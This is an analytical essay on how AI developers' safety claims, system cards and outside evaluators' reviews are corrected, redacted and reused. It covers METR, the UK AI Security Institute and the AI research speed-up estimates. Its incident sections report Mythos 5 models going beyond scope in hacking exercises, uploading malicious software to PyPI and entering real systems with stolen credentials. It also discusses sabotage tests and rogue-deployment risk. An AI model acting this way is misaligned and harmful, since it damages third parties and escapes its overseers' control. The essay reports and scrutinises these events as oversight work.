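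Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities, to make dangerous misaligned goals very unlikely. METR had seen private information about the changes in scale and training, and thought they might well be large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour offered no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Readers without that information could not have settled the disagreement.

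A developer can make inheritance easier to check by stating its conditions in advance. Anthropic (2025) did this in its pilot report on sabotage risk, which ended with a section on when its findings would apply to a future model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) treated this as a separate claim. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 likewise listed the assumptions that must hold before the assessment could cover other models. METR mostly agreed with the list but wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Another company might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunity to sabotage research there. A list like this at least lets a reader see which condition has failed, whereas a phrase like "largely the same" is too vague to test in that way.

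Before accepting that an old finding applies to a new model, a reader should check:

1. Which model and which document the developer is citing, with dates.
2. What is supposed to carry over: a description of safeguards, a test result or a conclusion about risk.
3. Whether the old document covers the new model. The February 2026 Risk Report's section on automated research, for example, applies to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, which excludes Mythos Preview.
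4. What has changed since then in the model's training, abilities, safeguards and users.
5. Whether the developer ran new tests, especially if the claim concerns behaviour.
6. Whether the old finding was itself inherited from a still older model.
7. Whether the developer has revised the old finding, or someone else has challenged it.

The last check is often the hardest, because revisions may turn up in a different document from the one that needs revising.

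### Changes inside a system card

Small corrections can be easy to follow. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 opens with a changelog that quotes the old and new wording of several changes. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic lowered a score on the MMMU-Pro benchmark from 70.7% to 70.6%. On the same day, it changed its description of a commitment made with Opus 4.5. The description had covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 and now covered "all future frontier models", which Anthropic said matched the original commitment. Under the new wording, the commitment does not apply to models that Anthropic does not regard as frontier.

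However, the card's title page gives only "February 2026", and Anthropic's server holds at least two versions. The changelog in one stops at 10 February. The other version, kept at a different address, has a further entry for 17 February that records a change to another reported score. Both versions list their changes openly, but someone with the earlier copy can't tell from it that a later one exists. Version identifiers are useful because "the Opus 4.6 system card" could refer to more than one version.

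Corrections to test conditions deserve as much attention as corrections to scores. In June, a correction listed in the changelog of the Opus 4.8 card replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in one section. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so the model could work with far more text than the card first indicated.

### Two reviews of the same report

Anthropic published its Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and it argued that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". METR received an unredacted version on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report in response and returned it on 3 March, and METR then updated its review.

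There are thus two documents titled METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one for each version of Anthropic's text. In both, METR agrees with the "very low but not negligible" rating, but its objections differ. An appendix to the March review lists all the objections METR dropped: two significant, six minor, and one that private correspondence had already resolved.

METR raised two significant issues with Anthropic's February text. The text concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, as a source of dangerous goals, but METR objected that misalignment could plausibly arise in other stages of training too. METR also said that Anthropic should specify what capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage, ideally in a form that someone could test. Neither objection appears in the main text of the March review, so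 someone who reads only that document may think the original report was better argued than it was.

METR (2026) presents both reviews on one page and recommends the review of the February version, because it assesses the report as METR first received it. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March text, but the February text is still on Anthropic's website. A public copy of the March text is hard to find, if one exists, so METR's list of the objections it dropped is the best available guide to what Anthropic changed, and a good one. Anthropic deserves credit for revising the report within a week of seeing the criticism and for letting METR publish both reviews.

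One of METR's reviews also contains a correction to one of Anthropic's own test results. The Opus 4.6 card reports the model's performance on SHADE-Arena, which measures how well a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems, which seems the right response. Readers of the original result would have to open METR's review to learn this.

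### The missing survey answer

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%.

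Eleven people chose it. Of the other five, three thought such a replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly said that the model didn't meet it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it means the person didn't answer the question, and Anthropic had counted the response as a no.

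METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests a more accurate summary: one participant did not answer directly, and after the follow-up the other fifteen put the chance below 50%.

The same error had already appeared in the Sabotage Risk Report, which gave the result as "0 of 16". In its March review of that report, METR objected that this overstated the evidence, since five people had initially answered otherwise. But METR then repeated the mistake by writing that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. The published account gave an outside evaluator no reason to suspect an error, and METR learned about the missing answer only through correspondence with Anthropic during the later review.

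One answer out of sixteen would not have changed METR's view of the overall risk, but METR had more serious complaints about the survey. An employee who saw a 45% chance of the model replacing a researcher would have counted as evidence against that possibility. The survey's title and introduction made clear that Anthropic was using it to rule a danger level in or out, and the company had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use.

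Here too METR (2026) published two reviews together in May and again recommended the original. In the original, METR calls the miscount a significant issue. In the updated review, it finds no problem with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but only because it assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence. The updated review therefore applies to a corrected text that Anthropic had not yet published when METR wrote the review, and it does not clear the February report itself.

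The original February text remains on Anthropic's website, and readers can recognise it by the sentence beginning "None of the participants believed". METR's review documents the error most clearly, giving the old wording alongside a better one. People who read only the Risk Report may never learn of the error. However, Anthropic told METR about the missing answer and did not redact METR's account of the mistake.

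### From three incidents to four

The correction Anthropic marked most openly was to a count of security incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. On 30 July, it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

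A large, exact number like 141,006 makes a search sound exhaustive. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic what period, models and kinds of evaluation the figure covered, and whether the company could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a run, and the agent had missed a set from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for an outside investigation by METR, before that investigation had reported anything.

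Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The July figure of three incidents in 141,006 and the September figure of four in 481 million do not show that the rate of incidents fell. The July total covered cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic believed the model could have got online. The September total also included many other evaluations, training exercises and logs, most of which probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The wider search is good but not conclusive evidence that Anthropic missed few similar incidents. Claude did the second stage alone, and METR had recommended in March that Anthropic use several different AI models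 for its important reviews.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said that a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought Claude had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

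To test the explanation, Anthropic reran the model from points midway through that transcript, with clearer signs that the environment was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic retracted its interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

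By then, according to a list by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic had repeated the July explanation in a letter to Congress, writing that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better.

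The July post is still online with its original figures. The September post links to it and explains what was wrong. Anyone who finds the July post first should look for the September post before repeating the count or the explanation.

The total number of known incidents is higher than four, since the September post leaves out a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute had reported it on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. In nine of the institute's 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain this case.

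These disclosures also matter to a reader who follows the Opus 5.5 card to the August Risk Report and stops there. They all came after the report's coverage date, so that reader will weigh Claims 2 and 3 without them, and Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the report's misalignment section is mainly about. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misalignment this severe, which weakens the part of Claim 3 that relies on the alignment assessment. It also wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how serious the consequences of known kinds of misalignment could be, and Claim 2 depends on that judgment. The incidents don't refute a "low" rating for catastrophe, because in the four that Anthropic assessed in September, the models kept to their assigned exercises, did not coordinate with other agents and made no attempt to hide the evidence.

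## How outside evaluators' findings reach the public

An outside evaluator's findings may appear as a summary in the developer's system card or as a report on the evaluator's own website. A government institute can publish its findings as an official post. Other findings stay in a private report that only the developer reads. The same work is often reported in several of these ways, and the choice affects who controls the wording.

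### Who controls the wording

Developers decide what goes into their own system cards. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and several others as external testers and wrote that it reports their findings in its cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is possible and relevant, so readers can't assume that a card covers everything outsiders found. OpenAI also wrote that outside testers of o3, an earlier model, received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. A published finding may therefore be about a version that customers never used.

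METR drafts the summaries of its tests for Anthropic's cards, but Anthropic can edit them before METR approves the final text, so the wording is a compromise. They used this arrangement for Opus 5.5 in September and for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November (METR, 2026). METR also posts the agreed text on its own website, under a note on who drafted and edited it.

The Mythos 5.2 summary was already dated when it came out, because it records METR's observations from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic published the card. In between, METR finished assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using far more internal information. METR therefore refers readers of the summary to the newer assessment, and notes that the snapshot it tested appears there as "Model 3 Early".

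An evaluator that publishes its own report has more control over what reaches the public, though a contract can still give the developer the final decision. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement that legally allowed OpenAI to stop it from sharing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, but this understanding was not binding.

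Evaluators have the most freedom when they need nothing from the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, from March 2023 to September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three cover models that anyone can download and test, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can also test other companies' models without their involvement once the models are on sale, but to test a model before release it needs the developer's permission, which comes with terms.

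The UK AI Security Institute writes its own posts and publishes them on a government website, but it needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. It has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations", so either company could presumably end its own.

Private reports can be useful because the developer can act on them quickly. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the model's release. METR also wrote a private report for each of the four companies it studied in early 2026. The public can't check what such reports contain or whether the developer acted on them.

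### One sentence about Opus 5.5

In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." In that determination, Anthropic judges that the model's AI research capabilities are at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1 and that the model remains far from substituting for the company's scientists and engineers. Anthropic also reports that its internal measures do not show that AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

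METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 now would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. METR based its answers mainly on how well the model handled long, difficult tasks, and called the evaluation preliminary.

"Consistent with" is accurate but weak. A tester's finding of no dramatic acceleration is consistent with Anthropic's determination, but depending on where "dramatic" begins, it might also be consistent with a speed-up somewhat above the doubling that Anthropic says it has not seen. METR also did not check compliance with Anthropic's thresholds.

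In the card's next sentence, Anthropic makes a separate judgement, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic doesn't claim it did. Anthropic cites its own Risk Report for the rating, but someone reading quickly could easily think the external testing supported both judgements.

Anthropic could have avoided most of this with a slightly longer sentence: "METR's preliminary tests, which did not check our thresholds, produced findings consistent with this determination." This is a small complaint, since the same card includes METR's full summary. But many people read only the executive summary, where the sentence doesn't name METR or mention the limits of its tests.

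### What METR left out about GPT-5

Readers of METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 had trouble telling which model METR had tested, because several ran under that name. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, answered in a comment on the forum LessWrong that it was gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model. He agreed that it would have been better for METR to specify this, and pointed out that section 5.1.3.7 of OpenAI's system card was clearer about it.

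Readers sometimes need to check the evaluator's account as well as the developer's. An evaluator that has spent weeks with one model may forget that readers don't know which model it tested.

In another comment, Sato listed what METR had redacted from the report: details and specific language about an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about the interim report of 1 August. He repeated METR's statement that none of the redactions had affected its conclusions or tone. Readers can use the list to judge how plausible that statement is, although the list doesn't prove it. Cutting long extracts of reasoning seems unlikely to hide a dangerous finding, but the extracts would have helped readers interpret the model's behaviour independently.

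Most people who read the report will never see the list, because few of them will look through a forum thread for it.

METR did only part of the outside testing of GPT-5. OpenAI says it coordinated external assessments of the model's ability to work autonomously for long periods, its tendency to scheme or deceive, its usefulness in planning laboratory work, and its hacking ability. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. A reader who finds one evaluator's report on GPT-5 can therefore expect others, based on different methods and possibly on different versions of the model.

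### How the caveats of a hacking test travel

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published a report on how well three OpenAI models (GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol) could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It is the hardest such network the institute has built, and its designers chose not to plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help.

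Three conditions affect what this result means. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the model can do, not what a member of the public could get it to do through OpenAI's products. Nobody was defending the network, and a security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. An error in the setup also gave the model a head start, which made the task somewhat easier than the institute had intended, though success in all 12 attempts suggests that the model was more capable than the task required.

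Not every summary included all three caveats: the disabled safeguards, the lack of defenders, and the setup error. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives only the first, explaining that the results therefore don't reflect performance in public use. The summary attached to Constantin's article, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), also mentions only the safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives all three in its opening paragraph.

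Thesis9 also reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. A reader who sees only "in five hours" in a headline could mistake the quickest run for a typical one.

Unless OpenAI revises its system cards, readers need to check the institute's report separately for the full caveats. OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 card on 17 November, two weeks before the report, and made its last recorded changes to the GPT-6 Astra card in September. OpenAI may have known some of the results by then, but neither card could quote the report.

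All three caveats make the result less alarming, so leaving them out exaggerates the danger. People usually worry about the opposite, that a developer will drop caveats that make its model look dangerous.

### Two accounts of the Mythos 5 incident

The institute can also report on incidents in which it was involved, as it did when Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. The institute had designed and supervised the exercise and Anthropic had built the model, so each had a reason to examine the other's share of the blame.

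Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* on 23 October, eleven weeks after the institute's incident report. The institute published a second post the same day, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an attack that nobody had authorised. Both organisations agree that the model's behaviour needs explaining. Neither treated a faulty test environment as the whole explanation, although in July Anthropic had tended to do so for its own incidents.

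The AI Security Institute's and Anthropic's accounts differ in emphasis. The institute's title includes a judgement, "failures", while Anthropic's is neutral. The institute also set out to draw wider lessons about oversight, including its own. On 1 October it had published an update on security changes to its testing environment and the work that remained. The response therefore covered oversight and security as well as the model's motives.

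Both October titles associate the incident with the institute, and neither names Mythos 5 or Anthropic. The blog summary of the August report mentions only "AI agents", so someone searching the institute's blog page for "Mythos 5" would find the October post but not the original incident report.

### What the contracts allow

In early 2026 METR tried to get more freedom than it had had with GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessors. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down.

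Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

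Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not announce it. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's view of it and then withdrawn. The public report names four participants, and it would have looked the same if a fifth had started and dropped out. Allowing silent exits is a reasonable way to persuade nervous companies to join a pilot, but it weakens any general conclusion about the industry, because the companies with the most to hide would have had the most reason to leave.

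Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. It says it removed some interesting supporting detail without noting this in the text.

METR also disclosed in a footnote that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced both the design of the pilot and its decisions about which redactions to resist. No contract term would reveal this pressure. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. One commenter on the post thought this footnote might be the most important part of the report, because it shows that the evaluator needs the relationship more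 than the company does.

Anthropic offered better terms in October, when it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. The company has no veto over what METR publishes, as Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require some redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out in its first sentence. METR can disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material, as it did in its November assessment of the company's research speed-up. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

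OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily.

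Under an agreement with OpenAI, the nonprofit research lab Transluce gets six weeks to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on each request for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined.

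The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will be able to study at least one. This is an odd restriction, since OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. If Transluce finds that a test misses deception in an internal model, it can tell OpenAI and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings, but the public would have to wait for evidence from a released model.

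Apollo Research will rely partly on conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system missed a week of activity, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits the conclusions. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

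Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organization's right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. That seems right, because readers can allow for restrictions they know about, but not for ones the evaluator has to keep secret.

| Arrangement | Can the developer block publication? | Redaction | Review, delay and other limits | Who pays |
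|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's summaries in Anthropic's cards, September and November 2026 | Anthropic controls the card; METR signs off on its summary | Anthropic can edit the draft | METR also posts the text on its own site | METR takes no payment |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, for conclusions that depend on non-public information | OpenAI reviews for confidential material | OpenAI must approve the post | METR takes no payment |
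| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but a company can leave silently before approving the use of its information | Companies can redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves | Draft a week ahead, for notice only | METR takes no payment |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | No | Anthropic can require some redactions | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether they matter | METR takes no payment |
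| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | No general veto, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can request delays; Apollo needs attestation or independent proof for what staff say | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |

The last column looks more reassuring than it should. METR takes no money for this work, but it accepts free model access and tokens from developers, and it could hardly test unreleased models without them. The pressures it described in the Frontier Risk Report came from this need for access, not from fees.

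Faculty, the AI business of the large consulting firm Accenture, will evaluate models and test their safeguards from inside Anthropic. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

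Pooled funding would remove one reason for evaluators to please the developer, but it would not by itself give them access or the right to publish their findings. The publication terms would therefore matter as much as the funding.

### What evaluators leave out

Readers can allow for these terms only if evaluators disclose them. In their 2025 paper *Audit Cards*, Leon Staufer, Mick Yang and colleagues found that most of the evaluation reports they examined omitted important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access to the model. They proposed that every evaluation come with a short record of who the auditors were, what they covered, how they worked, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result.

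By that standard, METR's recent summaries do fairly well. At the top of its post on Opus 5.5, METR says that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the draft. It then describes its access and the limits of its questions. The web page for the UK institute's Zero Energy report does worse at identifying the auditors. Under "Authors" it reads "No items found", followed by the team's name. There may be good security reasons not to name government staff who test hacking tools, but outsiders can't assess the team's background without names.

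Transluce has promised to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI in its final report, using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The report will also list the access Transluce requested but did not get, which is probably the information a developer would be least likely to volunteer.

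## What redaction does to a claim

Readers can usually fix an outdated citation by finding the newer document, but a redaction is harder to work around because only a few people may see the evidence. One claim, about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, shows the effects of redaction clearly because METR read both the public and the private version.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study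 of Anthropic or see the unredacted version of that study.

### Four kinds of speed

"Twice as fast" could refer to several different things, and the published figures for them are far apart.

| Quantity | Compared with | Figure for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Code that contributors merge per day | 2021 to 2024 | 8 times, second quarter of 2026 |
| Staff members' own sense of how fast they work | Working without the best internal model | About 12 times, October 2026 |
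| Speed of research with AI | The same research without AI | "Not yet" 2 times, July 2026 |
| Pace at which models improve on well-specified tasks | March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, October 2026 |

The code figure comes from an Anthropic blog post. Kwa (2026) points out that writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

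The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Even perfectly accurate answers would be weak evidence of how fast the models improve, because an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail.

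The last two rows are easy to confuse. The speed-up from AI compares the speed of research today with what it would be today without AI. The pace of model improvement is measured against the past, so it also reflects everything else that has changed since then, including the number of staff. If Anthropic had doubled its pace entirely by hiring, the pace would be 2 and the speed-up from AI would be 1. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The threshold involves both quantities, because applying it means comparing the current pace with the past and then judging whether AI is a plausible cause of the change.

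### From "not yet" to "met"

In its public Risk Report of 14 August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. Section 3.5.1 of the report makes the comparison with the past. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that Anthropic shows its models' capabilities growing faster than linearly there, but not fast enough to meet its definition of a doubling over the rate before AI helped. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a third quantity, an acceleration in the models' own ability to do research.

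Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but Brinsa reports that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used this version's figures for one leading indicator to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

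The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. Anthropic also had some reason to say "not yet" if it thought its estimate was probably too high. But nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic could have written a more informative sentence that was hardly any longer: "Our best estimate is just under 2, and we may already have passed it."

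The wording matters more because the threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, and "not yet" describes only the present. One indicator was at 1.97 and capabilities were growing faster than linearly, so readers in August would have wanted to know what Anthropic expected next.

In September, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures still showed no sustained doubling. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that keeps building better AI. Someone who read the card and the public Risk Report together might have settled on a figure between 1.5 and 2, but could not have told from either number that Anthropic's private estimate for July was already at the top of that range.

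Anthropic gave prospective investors a stronger hint. In early November, it wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published its two documents on 5 November. In its review of the August report's section on automated research, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. In its assessment of the acceleration, METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

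On 10 November Anthropic amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. The amendment therefore doesn't strictly contradict August's "not yet", which was about the present. It doesn't confirm METR's estimate either, because METR was measuring a pace Anthropic had already reached. A headline such as "Anthropic admits AI has doubled its research speed" would get both the quantity and the basis wrong.

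### How METR got to "about twice"

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

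For well-specified tasks, most of the team put Anthropic's current pace of improvement at roughly double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When METR varied its assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

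*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, an ordinary pace afterwards would also look like an acceleration.

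Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9. METR dated them by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which put them on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz thinks the internal data refutes the argument that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. With the public models alone, he writes, one could argue this.

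METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

A doubled pace of work and a speed-up from AI of less than 2 could both be correct, so the two quantities need to stay separate. As a rough example, if the old pace was 1, the present pace is 2, and AI is responsible for 0.8 of the difference, then the pace without that extra help would be 1.2, and AI would be making the work about 1.7 times as fast. The true figure may be higher, because this ignores any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

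Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That is a decent one-line summary, but it leaves out the well-specified tasks and METR's doubt about how far the result extends to messier work.

### What is missing, and what readers can still conclude

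Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. METR's table of redacted material lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing power), details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR also gives no separate figures for each stage of training. METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing the contents.

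Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore probably don't hide a single decisive number, and an outsider who saw everything might still have ended up with a range from 1.3 to 3.

A reader of the public version can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising faster than they used to. Every variant of the analysis that METR reported shows an acceleration, though the lowest barely shows one. The reader has little way to check the size of the acceleration and no way to check how much of it is due to AI.

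The missing material on bottlenecks is more serious. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anyone forecasting that year would want to examine this finding first, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

Readers have to trust METR on this finding, and METR acknowledges that they must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". There are some grounds for trust, since METR took no payment and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. However, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the project. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict of interest reviewed their work.

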